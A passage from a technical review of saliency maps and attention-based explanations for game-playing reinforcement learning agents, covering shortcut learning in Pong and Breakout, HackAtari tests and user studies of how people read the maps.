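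When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation with distance almost vanished or even changed sign for four of the five, and only enemy 1 kept a weak correlation in the expected direction. Something other than distance must have produced most of the pattern in ordinary play. For instance, the player might meet enemies mostly in corridors where the network is sensitive to any disturbance. Watching more episodes would not have revealed this, because the same coincidence would have appeared in all of them.

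The gradient maps provide no useful evidence here. The paper reports that the slope, correlation and p-value are all exactly zero for every enemy the researchers moved. No regression gives that combination, so these entries look more like the result of a blank map or a failed calculation than a finding.

Again, the interpretation of the map was wrong, but the map itself may still have been faithful. The claim was about avoiding enemies, yet the study did not report whether the agent dodged when an enemy suddenly came close. If the agent kept to its usual route, the unchanged map would faithfully show a policy that ignores distance, but if it dodged, the map would have missed something that affected its behavior.

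### The opponent in Pong

An example from Pong shows how much a sensible-looking saliency map can leave out. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) made saliency maps of ordinary deep agents that played the game well. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which are the only things that move and are what a person would want the agent to use.

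The agents averaged 16.4 points in ordinary Pong, where a perfect score is 21, a human scores 14.6 and random play scores −20.7. Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible without changing how it played. The ball and the agent's own paddle looked the same, but the agents could no longer return the ball, and their scores fell to the level of random play.

This happens because Pong's built-in opponent moves up when the ball is above its paddle and down when the ball is below, so its height closely follows the ball's. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded both heights every ten frames and found a correlation of 0.996. An agent that lines up its paddle with the opponent's will therefore be in nearly the right place. Training doesn't penalise this, because the opponent is always there and always follows the ball.

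A saliency map scores each object by how much it affects the policy's output, and different policies can produce the same scores. One policy could move its paddle to the height of the ball and use the opponent's position to choose a shot. Another could move its paddle to the height of the opponent's paddle and use the ball only for timing. Blurring the ball or either paddle would disturb both policies, so both could produce a map with all three objects bright. The map would not show whether the agent is using the opponent's position to beat it or as a stand-in for the ball's. Delfosse and colleagues found the dependence on the opponent's paddle only because they had also built an agent that decides through readable concepts, and its decision rule compared the heights of the two paddles.

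They use the result to question both the faithfulness of such maps and their level of detail. The criticism about detail is well founded. The one about faithfulness needs more evidence, because the map did mark the opponent, and the opponent turned out to be essential. Any error would have to be in the brightness of the ball. Hiding the ball while leaving the opponent visible would test this. If the agent still played well, the ball would be less important than the map suggested. On the current evidence, the mistake was to conclude from three bright objects that the agent was playing for the right reasons.

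Hiding the opponent also produces frames that the agent never saw in training, so its performance may have collapsed because the frames were unfamiliar. A smaller change avoids most of this problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) kept the opponent visible but made it stand still whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. The opponent then looks normal, but its position no longer indicates where the ball is. A DQN agent went from winning by 19 points to losing by 15, and an agent trained with PPO, an actor-critic algorithm, went from winning by 18 to losing by 15.

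Agents do not always develop this dependence. One trained with IMPALA, an actor-critic method that used a more elaborate network, scored 9 in the ordinary game and 6 in the altered one, a difference within the margin of error. However, it scored lower than the other agents in the ordinary game, so someone comparing them on that score would have chosen one of the others.

Greydanus and colleagues suspected that their Pong agent had overfitted to one opponent. They could also have tested this easily by freezing the opponent at the right moment.

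### Games that people find easier

Blüml and colleagues' frozen opponent belongs to HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 altered versions of 33 Atari games. The games' source code isn't public, so the researchers change values in the console's memory while the game runs. To freeze the opponent, they check the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever the ball is approaching the agent, they overwrite the opponent's vertical position with its previous value.

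Most of the changes make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. Earlier tests had often made games harder, and an agent's worse performance on a harder game is weak evidence about how it played the original. To check that people could easily cope with the changes, Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 participants. Each practised one of 15 games, played it for 15 minutes and then played an altered version. People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, though some of this improvement may have come from practice, since everyone played the altered version last.

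The agents mostly did much worse. These are typical scores before and after some of the changes:

| Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout: all bricks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Breakout: ball and paddle red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Boxing: player's figure red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Space Invaders: shields shifted by three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
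| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep agents consistently rely on shortcuts, whatever the algorithm. The drops in score are too large and widespread to be accidents, but they don't all have the same explanation. The frozen-opponent test breaks one known correlation and leaves everything else normal, so a drop in score suggests that the agent relied on that correlation. Other changes are less specific, because a version of the game that is easy for people may still look nothing like what the agent saw in training. If the agent fails there, it lacks a general skill, but the failure doesn't show what it used instead.

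In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb up to her captive joey, but Delfosse and colleagues point out that punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. The agents had learned only to punch monkeys, so removing the monkeys takes away their main source of reward. Their scores are better evidence of a badly designed reward than of a misleading cue on the screen.

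Blüml and colleagues tested policies but made no maps of the altered games, so their results cannot show that any map was wrong. They do show how little a reader can learn from a correct map. The Breakout agents failed when only the colours of the ball and paddle changed. An accurate map of these agents would presumably highlight the ball, and most people would take this to mean that the agent tracks the ball's position. But that highlighting is equally consistent with a network that recognises a ball and with one that responds to a small patch of one particular brightness.

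### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues still recommend saliency maps as a way of finding things to test. The study of attention trajectories by Beylier and colleagues is the fullest attempt so far to use maps like this. Its main measure, the h-profile, gives each object's share of the saliency, averaged over 50 fixed frames. They use layer-wise relevance propagation to find which neurons in the network's last hidden layer contributed most to the output, and keep those that make up 90 per cent of the total. For each neuron, they trace the relevance back to the pixels and add up the amount that lands on each object:

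h(o) = average over frames of Σₖ Rₖ · Rₖ(o)

Here Rₖ is the relevance of neuron *k*, and Rₖ(o) is the part of its relevance that comes from object *o*. If two neurons have relevance 0.7 and 0.3, and the ball accounts for half of the first neuron's relevance and a tenth of the second's, the ball's score for that frame is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38.

They trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms and computed the profile throughout training. In all four groups, saliency shifted early on from the bricks and the displayed score towards the ball and paddle, before the agents' scores improved. The bricks' share of saliency later climbed back to about 60 per cent in DQN and in QR-DQN, a variant that predicts a range of possible returns, but stayed near 20 per cent in A2C and PPO.

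This suggested that the first two groups depended on how the bricks looked, so Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their reward, while A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. As a control, they recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of pixels. This affected none of the groups. Changing the game therefore confirmed a weakness that matched a pattern in the maps but that the ordinary scores had not shown.

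They also looked for the cause by training agents with replay buffers of different sizes. DQN and QR-DQN store past experience in this buffer and learn from it repeatedly, which could give rare arrangements of bricks more influence. Larger buffers raised the bricks' share from about 25 to about 60 per cent, and DQN agents with small buffers coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker in QR-DQN, and each setting had only three agents, but changing the training procedure gives much better evidence of the cause than comparing finished agents.

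The weakness may not extend to other DQN agents. In Blüml and colleagues' tests, turning all the bricks red did not lower a DQN agent's score, which went from 123 to 144. The two groups trained their agents differently and may have used colours that differ in brightness once the frame is converted to greyscale. It would be unwise to assume from Beylier and colleagues' result that any given DQN agent relies on the bricks.

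Their second study used a version of Pong with two balls. Some agents earned points only for hitting the first ball, while others earned points for hitting either. The profiles of the two groups separated almost completely. In 100 trials where an agent could reach only one ball, it usually went for the ball with the larger share of saliency, even when the researchers had swapped the balls' colours. Agents that earned nothing from the second ball still had some saliency on it and sometimes went after it. The profile therefore predicts which ball an agent prefers, but this is fairly easy to predict because the reward shapes both the saliency and the preference.

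The third study is less convincing. Simulated arms pressed buttons using both vision and proprioception, the sense of where the joints are. Agents trained with fixed buttons relied more on proprioception, while those trained with moving buttons gave the buttons more visual saliency. Beylier and colleagues suggest that the first group had overfitted to the fixed positions. But the agents with moving buttons averaged −4.5 points against 76.4 for the others, so the study compared agents that had not mastered their task with agents that had. With gradient maps, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically conclusive. Moving the buttons for agents trained with fixed ones would have tested the overfitting explanation directly.

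The measure has limits. Someone has to decide in advance what counts as an object, and relations such as distance and speed, which matter a lot in Pong, are hard to label. An object's size also affects its share. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball, its share rose in untrained networks. Comparing agents on the same frames helps avoid mistaking such effects for learning. In A2C and PPO, the actor and the critic both use the last hidden layer, so an object's large share may reflect the value estimate more than the choice of action.

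They preferred relevance propagation because it places more of its relevance on the labelled objects, whereas the gradient and blur methods put over 60 per cent on the background. This makes the maps tidier and easier to total, but not more faithful, since a network may well respond to the background. Their main findings are better supported by repeating the analysis with other saliency methods, which gave shares of different sizes but the same preference for bricks in DQN and QR-DQN.

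Another way to study maps over the course of training is to compare them with where people look. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a 2021 study by Guo, Zhang and colleagues, compared blur-style maps of PPO agents with the gaze of human players. According to Beylier and colleagues, the maps grew more like human gaze as training went on, and greater resemblance went along with better scores. This describes how the maps change during learning, but it doesn't show that one causes the other, since scores and resemblance could both rise simply because training continues. The comparison also doesn't test whether an agent plays for the right reasons. People playing Pong presumably watch the ball and both paddles, so the maps of the agents that depended on the opponent would have matched human gaze fairly well.

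## What users understand from the maps

Even an accurate saliency map can leave someone with a wrong idea of how an agent plays. Atrey and colleagues checked published claims and showed that specialists read too much into maps. Finding out what other people understand from maps requires an experiment in which some participants watch the agent with maps, others watch it without, and everyone answers questions that have known answers. The questions test each participant's mental model, or working understanding of how the agent decides. Few researchers have run such experiments on game-playing agents, and most found that maps helped a little or not at all, though one of the earliest experiments found the clearest benefit.

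### Spotting a planted fault

Greydanus and colleagues surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University about two Breakout agents from their hint-pixel experiment. The overfit agent relied on the planted hints, and the control agent had only random values in their place. The students watched a video of each agent without maps and answered multiple-choice questions, then watched the same videos with maps and answered again. One question was which agent had the more robust strategy:

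| | Can't tell | Overfit agent | Control agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video alone | 16.1% (5 students) | 48.4% (15) | 35.5% (11) |
| Video with maps | 16.1% (5) | 25.8% (8) | 58.1% (18) |

The students also judged which piece of visual information each agent mainly used. Without maps, 67.7 per cent said that the overfit agent used the ball. With maps, by coincidence the same share said it used the hint pixels. For the control agent, the share who chose the ball fell from 41.9 per cent without maps to 32.3 per cent with them. Greydanus and colleagues suggest that the maps showed several objects at once, in which case a question about one main object had no clear right answer.

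The same students answered both times, and no group watched the videos twice without maps. Some students may have changed their minds because they saw the videos again, or because they guessed what the new colours were meant to show. This could explain part of the net shift of seven people in the table, but it is much less likely to explain why 21 students named a few pixels at the edge of the screen.

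Twenty-one students named the hint pixels that the overfit agent relied on, but only 18 chose the control agent as more robust. At least three students therefore noticed the problem and still did not choose the control agent.

### Predicting the next move

In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), the paper that introduced object masking, Iyer and colleagues found that object saliency maps did not help people predict a Pacman agent's next moves. One group used the maps, another used plain screenshots, and both predicted equally well.

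The maps affected how people reasoned but did not make their predictions more accurate over the whole test. On one screen with several things that might attract the agent, 75 per cent of the screenshot group predicted that it would go left, and nearly all of them mentioned a cherry there. In the map group, 60 per cent predicted that it would carry on down, and they pointed to the dots below. Here the maps drew people away from what a human player would probably want. Participants could also match maps to the scenes they came from. Iyer and colleagues call this a prerequisite for explaining behaviour, but it is a modest one, because someone can match a map to a scene just by recognising the layout.

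Anderson, Dodge and colleagues reported the most detailed experiment in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) and analysed it further in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. They built their own game so that every participant would judge the same 14 decisions. In the game, the agent controls a tank surrounded by four quadrants and has to attack something in one of them. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its friends take damage.

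Each session had one of four conditions:

- The control group saw the game, the agent's action and the score.
- The saliency group also saw five maps, one each for health, size, tanks, type of building, and friend or enemy.
- The rewards group saw bars that split each action's Q-value into six kinds of expected gain or loss, such as damage to an enemy fort.
- The "everything" group saw both maps and bars.

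Anderson and colleagues made the maps by altering one property of one object, for example turning a friend into an enemy, and recording how much the Q-value changed. At each decision, participants clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack and gave their reason. They saw the agent's action and the explanation only afterward, so an explanation could help only with later predictions.

After the last decision, participants described how the agent worked. The researchers marked the descriptions out of 100, with small bonuses and deductions, on whether they said that the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies and not friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. The last column below follows from the published test statistics:

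| Comparison of description scores | p-value | Share of the variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Maps and bars, against neither | 0.005 | 12% |
| Everyone who saw bars, against everyone who did not | 0.012 | 5% |
| Everyone who saw maps, against everyone who did not | 0.086 | 2% |

Only the group that saw both did significantly better than the control group, by about 23 points. The effect of the maps was marginal, but that does not show they have no effect. The study had 124 participants, and would have needed roughly 320 for an 80 per cent chance of a significant result if maps account for 2 per cent of the variation in scores.

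The two kinds of explanation also seemed to teach people different things. The agent had a flaw that Anderson and colleagues call paranoia. It sometimes attacked its friends at random during training, and its Q-values still included large penalties for doing so even when it was about to attack an enemy. All eight participants who noticed this had seen the reward bars. The main insight credited to the maps was that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death. Of the 15 people who mentioned this, 10 had seen maps, but seven or eight would be expected by chance because about half of all participants had seen them.

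### When more explanation made predictions worse

At three of the 14 decisions (the sixth, ninth and eleventh), the everything group made the fewest correct predictions and the control group the most. Anderson and colleagues think the everything group had too much to take in. That group's display had 24 reward bars, each with five maps. In the 2019 paper, the everything group ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

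The pattern in the predictions is weaker evidence than it looks, because with four groups, any one of them would come last at three or four of the 14 decisions by chance, and each group had only about 31 people. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison also wasn't quite fair, because the everything group could see four rows of maps and the saliency group only one. The everything group may therefore have taken longer more because of the extra maps than because maps and bars are difficult to combine.

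The sixth decision suggests another reason for the poor predictions. The agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health, and one control participant predicted this by assuming that it would pick the weakest target. A participant in the everything group predicted wrongly and wrote that the agent "attacks enemies with more HP" (health points), which is one of the rules that earned marks in the final description. A participant could therefore learn the rule the designers had in mind and predict the agent's actions less accurately, because the agent didn't always follow it.

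At two decisions, the agent counterintuitively attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of its kind, and no group beat the 25 per cent expected from guessing. At four easier decisions, at least 75 per cent of the control group was right, which left explanations little room to help. Nobody's accuracy improved noticeably over the session.

Puri and colleagues also tested SARFA by having people solve chess puzzles with the help of saliency maps. They present the study as evidence that the maps give people useful information. Solving a puzzle is a different task from predicting what the engine will do, because a map of a strong program's move works as a hint. If the map highlights the right pieces, a player may find the solution without learning anything about how the program found it.

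### Choosing the scenes matters more than adding maps

For their 2021 Pacman paper, Huber and colleagues trained three agents with different rewards: one with the game's ordinary points, one that earned points only for eating power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. They showed short videos of each agent to 133 people recruited online. Half the participants saw scenes picked at random from the agent's play. The other half saw important scenes, which an algorithm chose by finding varied moments when the best action had a much higher Q-value than the second best. In each half, only some of the videos had a green saliency map laid over them.

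Participants described each agent's strategy and chose up to three objects that mattered most to it. The researchers wrote an answer key beforehand, and participants lost points for wrong choices. Participants also compared the agents in pairs and picked the one they would want to play on their behalf. They earned a bonus if they chose the one that scored higher.

| Scenes | Maps | Object score, all three agents | Pairs judged correctly | Satisfaction, out of 5 |
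|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | No | 1.50 | 54% | 3.17 |
| Typical | Yes | 0.73 | 65% | 3.12 |
| Important | No | 2.50 | 70% | 3.63 |
| Important | Yes | 2.55 | 71% | 3.52 |

Better scenes helped people identify the important objects, both without maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p = 0.00003). They also improved the comparisons, but the improvement was significant only in the groups without maps. Adding maps made no significant difference to either task.

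Huber and colleagues used one-sided tests that could detect only whether maps helped. With typical scenes, people with maps had worse object scores, so the p-value was 0.965. A one-sided test for harm would have given about 0.035. This is only a hint of harm, because they had not planned to test for it and made several comparisons, but it is a reason to use tests that can detect both help and harm.

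Huber and colleagues also report two marginally significant benefits. With typical scenes, maps raised the share of correct comparisons from 54 to 65 per cent (p = 0.062). With important scenes, they raised the average score for the written descriptions from 1.50 to 2.13 (p = 0.088). Huber and colleagues compare the second result with the p-value of 0.086 in the tank experiment. Their evidence is weaker than it looks from this comparison, because an ordinary two-sided test would roughly double the 0.088 to 0.18.

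The better descriptions came mainly from people who said that the agent paid attention to the area around Pacman. The maps highlighted that area, so these participants had read them correctly, and the answer key counted Pacman's position as a source of information for all three agents. But the study can't show whether the agents depended on that area, which is a question about the maps' faithfulness.

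Most participants seem to have paid the maps little attention. Fewer than a third of their justifications for answers about objects mentioned the green highlighting, and the share was lower for the comparisons. Participants mostly cited what the agent did in the video. One wrote that the highlighting was not "useful or relevant", and another thought it needed to be bigger or more prominent.

### Recent studies

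Newer work has not settled what users understand from the maps. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024), participants looked at maps for Super Mario Bros., Enduro and Seaquest and answered a yes-or-no question about whether the explanation was reasonable and matched their own understanding. Their answers measure how plausible the explanation seemed to them, not whether they understood the agent.

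*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) focused on how maps are drawn. Each of its 90 participants judged 60 maps, with 30 people assigned to each of three visual styles. A similar experiment with game-playing agents could show whether the green overlay contributed to the problem in the Pacman study.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) used a better test of understanding, though its explanations were not saliency maps. It randomly assigned 70 people to see explanations or not, then asked them why an agent had failed at a task that involved gathering ingredients and completing a recipe. That question has a right answer, so participants could get it wrong even if they found the explanation convincing.

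### Why people misread the maps

A saliency map shows which parts of the input the network is sensitive to, but not how it uses them. The maps in the tank game recorded only the size of a change in the Q-value, so a friend the agent avoided hitting and an enemy it tried to hit could be equally bright. The reward bars showed whether values were positive or negative, which probably explains why only people who saw them noticed the agent's paranoia.

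Saliency maps are also hard to interpret when two properties occupy the same pixels. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) point out this difficulty in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, a study of image classifiers for which they drew abstract animals whose colour and shape could each influence the network. If a map highlights an animal, the network might be using its colour, its shape or both. Similarly, a highlighted ghost in Pacman doesn't show whether the agent has noticed that the ghost is blue and therefore safe to eat.

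To understand why an agent acts, people must also infer its goals. Huber and colleagues found that well-chosen scenes helped people identify what the agents were pursuing, such as power pills. Maps helped people identify what information the agents used, but did not help them tell the three agents' goals apart. The researchers think this may be because the agents did not attend directly to the objects they were pursuing. They also suggest that maps are harder to read for agents than for image classifiers because people have to infer long-term behaviour.

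People interpret saliency maps using everyday assumptions about attention. In pilot studies for the Pacman experiment, some participants thought an agent was good when it had not yet learned what mattered. Its attention was spread over the screen, and they took this to mean that it was considering more information. A participant in the main study wasn't sure whether to prefer an agent that "looked" around the board or one that focused on a small area. Either could be the better player, and users can't tell which from the map alone.

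Speed makes maps harder to use. The Pacman videos ran at 30 frames a second and the agent made a new decision every four frames, so each map stayed on screen for about an eighth of a second. The clip around each chosen moment lasted less than three seconds. Huber and colleagues smoothed the changes between maps and let people pause, but concluded that this was not enough. Speed can't fully explain why the maps helped so little, because participants in the tank game had static maps and up to eight minutes for most decisions, and the benefit was still marginal.

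The maps in the Pacman study also barely depended on which action they were supposed to explain, as the randomisation test had shown. A map that highlights the area around Pacman whichever way he turns can't help anyone predict the turn. In the tank game, each action had its own maps, but the saliency group saw only those for the action the agent had chosen. Without the other maps for comparison, they could not see what made that action better than the others.

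The instructions may have added to the confusion. Anderson and colleagues told participants that a saliency map was "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". The map instead measured how much a Q-value would change if an object were larger, healthier or on the other side. A person's gaze suggests interest and intention, and people don't see what is outside it, but a network may still use information from the dark parts of a saliency map. None of these experiments compared the eyeball description with a more literal one, so the size of its effect is unknown.

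People with AI experience may get more from the maps. Among the 17 people in the Pacman comparison task who had studied or researched AI, those with maps got an average of 2.25 or 2.5 of the three comparisons right, depending on which scenes they saw. Those who saw important scenes without maps averaged 1.6. Each condition had only four or five such people, so the result only justifies running a larger study. Huber and colleagues take it as a further sign that raw heat maps may be better suited to debugging than to ordinary users.

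### Why the hint pixels were easy to find

The students in the Breakout survey could answer the question just by knowing where the network was sensitive. The hint pixels have no role in Breakout, so an agent that relies on them must be doing something odd. The students did not have to judge whether the agent was using the pixels well or predict its next move. The blur method barely distinguishes between actions, but this didn't matter because the agent needed the hints for every move.

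The hints were in the same place in every frame, which made them easy to follow even in a video. The students could also compare the overfit agent's map with that of a sound agent playing the same game. Because the two agents played almost identically, the students could learn little from the video alone. In the Pacman study, the agents behaved differently, so participants could learn a lot by watching them and needed the maps less.

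The result therefore supports using maps to find agents that depend on something irrelevant to the task. It doesn't show that people would notice an agent that uses a relevant object in the wrong way. For example, the maps of the Pong agents that depended on their opponent's paddle looked sensible.

### How to test what people understand

A good experiment starts with agents whose faults the researchers know. One agent could rely on hint pixels, another on its opponent's position, and a third could have no known fault. Planting a fault in the training data isn't enough, because the network may not learn it. Sixt and colleagues checked whether their classifier had learned the planted fault by changing one property of an image at a time. Changing the animal's colour, which they had linked to the right answer, reversed the classifier's decision in 7.1 per cent of cases, compared with 2.6 per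 cent for the background, which they had not linked to anything. The background changes had no consistent direction of effect. Researchers can run the same check on an agent by changing the game, for example by freezing the opponent while the ball approaches.

Researchers need to check the maps against the network before showing them to study participants. Otherwise, if participants fail to find a fault in the policy, the researchers can't tell whether the map was inaccurate or the participants misread it.

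The experiment also needs a group that sees the same scenes for the same amount of time but gets no explanation. Using a separate group avoids the main weakness of the Breakout survey. Another group that sees maps from a network with random weights would also be useful. If this group does as well as people with real maps, the benefit comes from looking at the picture more carefully, not from information about the agent in the maps.

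Researchers should also compare maps with a simple alternative. Sixt and colleagues showed some of their 240 participants only example images, sorted by how strongly the classifier favoured each answer. They also tested two more elaborate explanations, neither of which was a saliency map, and neither beat the example images. For an agent, the alternative could be a set of well-chosen clips, which helped people more than maps did in the Pacman study.

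Before the main task, participants should practise reading maps and pass a short test. Huber and colleagues made people retake a quiz until they got everything right, though this evidently didn't prevent all misunderstandings. The instructions should say what the map measures, for example "the agent's scores for its possible moves change most when we blur the bright areas". Giving half the participants the eyeball description instead would show how much the metaphor affects the way people read the maps.

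The tasks should then test what people can do with their understanding:

- Predict the agent's action in new situations, including some where a sensible person would act differently. Easy cases make every group look good.
- Say whether an agent has a fault and what it is. The sound agent shows how often people report faults that don't exist.
- Choose which change to the game would alter the agent's action, as Gyevnar and Towers propose.

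Suppose that 75 per cent of people with maps and 20 per cent of people without them identify the agent that uses hint pixels, but only 25 per cent with maps and 20 per cent without identify the one that follows its opponent. The maps would help people notice when an agent relies on irrelevant parts of the screen, but not when it misuses relevant ones. Averaging the two results would hide this difference. Anderson and colleagues make a similar point about their 14 decisions, where adding up the results would have cancelled out the differences between situations.

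The groups also have to be larger than in most of these studies. If maps raise the share of people who answer a question correctly from 50 to 65 per cent, a study using only that question needs about 170 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Asking each person about several agents reduces this number, although answers from the same person are not independent.

Satisfaction ratings can show whether people would tolerate an explanation, but not whether they understood the agent. In the Pacman study, people who saw typical scenes with maps were almost exactly as satisfied as those who saw the same scenes without them, even though the group with maps had object scores only half as high. Asking people whether they would trust the system in use is no more reliable. In pilot studies for the experiment with abstract animals, Sixt and colleagues found that participants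 judged a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased.

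## Attention and other explanations trained alongside the action

A post-hoc explanation is computed separately from the decision it describes, so the two can disagree. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that they must disagree in some cases, because an explanation that always matched an opaque model would be the same as the model, and nobody would need the opaque version. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and a user who can't tell which cases are wrong can't rely on any of them. For decisions such as bail and parole, Rudin prefers models simple enough for people to understand.

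Matching a model's outputs isn't enough either, because an explanation can predict them and still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. A simpler model could reproduce its predictions using race, which is correlated with both, even though the original never used race. The same problem arises with the Pong agents that depended on their opponent's paddle. The paddle and the ball are almost always at the same height, so a copy that followed the ball would predict the agents' moves well but wrongly suggest that they depended on the ball.

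An explanation can arguably be accurate enough for a stated purpose, but the user has to know where it is accurate. The maps of the hint-pixel agents only had to show that the policy depended on the hints, so errors elsewhere in the picture would not have mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly prefer to measure how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs. An explanation that is right 90 per cent of the time can help an engineer choose which fault to look for first, but it can't justify approving a driving policy if the errors might all involve pedestrians.

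Rudin's argument also applies less directly to saliency maps than to simpler models that copy a policy. A blur map can be exactly right about what it measures while leaving out nearly everything else. Rudin objects to such omissions separately, because a map shows where a network is sensitive but not what it does with the information. In one of her examples, a photograph's map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as its map of the evidence for "flute".

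### Whether the action depends on the explanation

Building an explanation into a policy avoids Rudin's main objection only if the policy has to use the explanation to compute its action. If the policy could act the same way without it, the explanation is another output that can be wrong.

Two experiments can check whether a policy's explanation determines its action. Suppose a driving policy displays "pedestrian ahead" and brakes. The first experiment changes the message to "road clear" and leaves the camera image alone. If the car still brakes, the message did not cause the braking. The second experiment holds the message at "road clear" and changes the image. If the car now brakes for some images and not for others, information from the image is reaching the brakes without passing through the message. A policy can pass the first experiment and fail the second if the message is only one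 of several influences on the action.

### Soft attention

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, tried to force the action through a readable step. Their Atari agent first turns the frame into a grid of 27 by 20 locations. Each location *i* has a key kᵢ, a list of numbers used for matching, and a value vᵢ, a list of numbers to pass on. An LSTM, a recurrent network that serves as the agent's memory, produces four queries at each step. For a query q, the weight of location *i* and the answer returned to the LSTM are

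Aᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

a = Σᵢ Aᵢ vᵢ

The weights add up to 1, and the map displays them over the frame. The attention is "soft" because every location gets some weight, however small. The LSTM chooses the action, and these four answers are the only information it gets about the current frame.

Across 57 games, the agent with the bottleneck had a median score of 407 per cent, compared with 285 per cent for an ordinary network, on a scale where random play is 0 and human play is 100. When Mott and colleagues trained agents whose queries could not change with the situation, scores fell in six of seven games.

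Even so, a weight does not measure how much a location contributes, because the contribution also depends on the value. Suppose three locations have matching scores of 4, 1 and 0, and each value is a single number:

| Location | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.94 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Paddle | 0.05 | 2 | 0.09 |
| Bricks | 0.02 | 80 | 1.37 |

The map would show a bright ball and nearly invisible bricks, although the bricks contribute more to the answer. Mott and colleagues checked for this by zeroing every weight below a tenth of the largest and running the agent again. Scores in Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest and Space Invaders stayed broadly the same, so the agents did not need the faintest locations to play well. The check is informative when attention is concentrated in a few places. But some of the four maps were spread widely, and the threshold removes little from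 a map whose weights are mostly similar.

In another experiment, Mott and colleagues pasted a fish into the picture in Seaquest at a time and place where fish never appear. The attention moved to the fish, and the agent turned and fired at it. Because the fish existed only in the picture, the shot had no effect, and the agent turned back and fired again. They take this as evidence that attention directly influences the action. The agent clearly responded to the fish, but an agent without attention might have done so too. A more specific test would be to paste in the fish and force its attention weights to zero. If the agent still turned, information about the fish would be reaching it by some route other than attention to the fish.

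Attention maps have one advantage over blur maps, which can't show that an agent depends on a corridor being empty. In Ms. Pac-Man, the attention often ran along empty corridors ahead of the player. In Breakout and Space Invaders, it rested on points that a ball or bullet would later cross, which Mott and colleagues call "trip wires". An empty place can be bright on an attention map because the network reads the value at that location whether or not anything is there. But a bright corridor doesn't establish that the agent is planning a route along it. Testing that claim requires an intervention such as moving a ghost into the corridor.

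The agent computes its attention weights before it compares the actions, so it produces one set of maps for all of them. The same weights also feed the value estimate. When Mott and colleagues applied the blur method to their Ms. Pac-Man agent, one attention map matched the regions that affected the action and another matched those that affected the value. Without that test, a reader could have mistaken one map for the other.

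### An attention module the policy can ignore

Nikulin and colleagues used a looser design, in which a module computes one attention weight for each location and multiplies the features there by it. The network's ordinary layers then process the result. The weights don't have to add up to 1. If the module's parameters are all zero, every weight equals ln 2, or about 0.69, and the network works like one without attention.

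The policy therefore doesn't have to use the attention weights to choose its actions. Even when the weights vary between locations, later layers can undo the differences. A location with an attention weight of 0.1 and a weight of 10 in the next layer has the same effect as a location where both are 1. This may help explain why adding the attention module didn't reduce performance. The agent with the module averaged 624 points in Breakout and 2,440 in Seaquest, compared with 618 and 1,920 for the unmodified agent.

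A second version produced sharper maps but usually played worse. In BeamRider it scored 866 points, against 6,949 for the unmodified agent. Nikulin and colleagues traced part of the drop in score to a step that sums the features over the whole screen, which discards their positions.

They also compared the maps with recordings of where human players looked. On their first measure, a score of 0 means the map is no brighter where people looked than elsewhere. The coarser maps scored between 0.5 and 1.7, but the sharper ones scored −0.14 in Ms. Pac-Man and −0.23 in Space Invaders. They say every model did better than chance, but these two negative scores contradict that. A high score would show only that a map resembled human gaze.

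### What reaches a bright location

Both designs attach weights to locations in a processed grid, and each location combines information from a wider area of the frame. In Mott and colleagues' agent, each location covers 20 by 20 pixels after the first two layers, but neighbouring locations are only 8 pixels apart, so the areas they cover overlap. In the standard Atari network that Nikulin and colleagues extended, each location covers 36 by 36 pixels, or about 18 per cent of the 84 by 84 frame. A bright spot drawn at the centre of such an area could be caused by a ball near the area's edge. Nikulin and colleagues avoid overstating the precision by colouring the whole area, which makes their maps coarse.

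In Mott and colleagues' agent, a recurrent layer before the attention step spreads information further. It mixes every location with its immediate neighbours at each time step, so information could cross the whole grid in fewer than 30 steps. A location that is bright now might hold a trace of an enemy that was on the far side of the screen a moment ago. The LSTM after the attention step also has memory, so the action can depend on attention outputs from earlier frames, while the map shows only the current weights.

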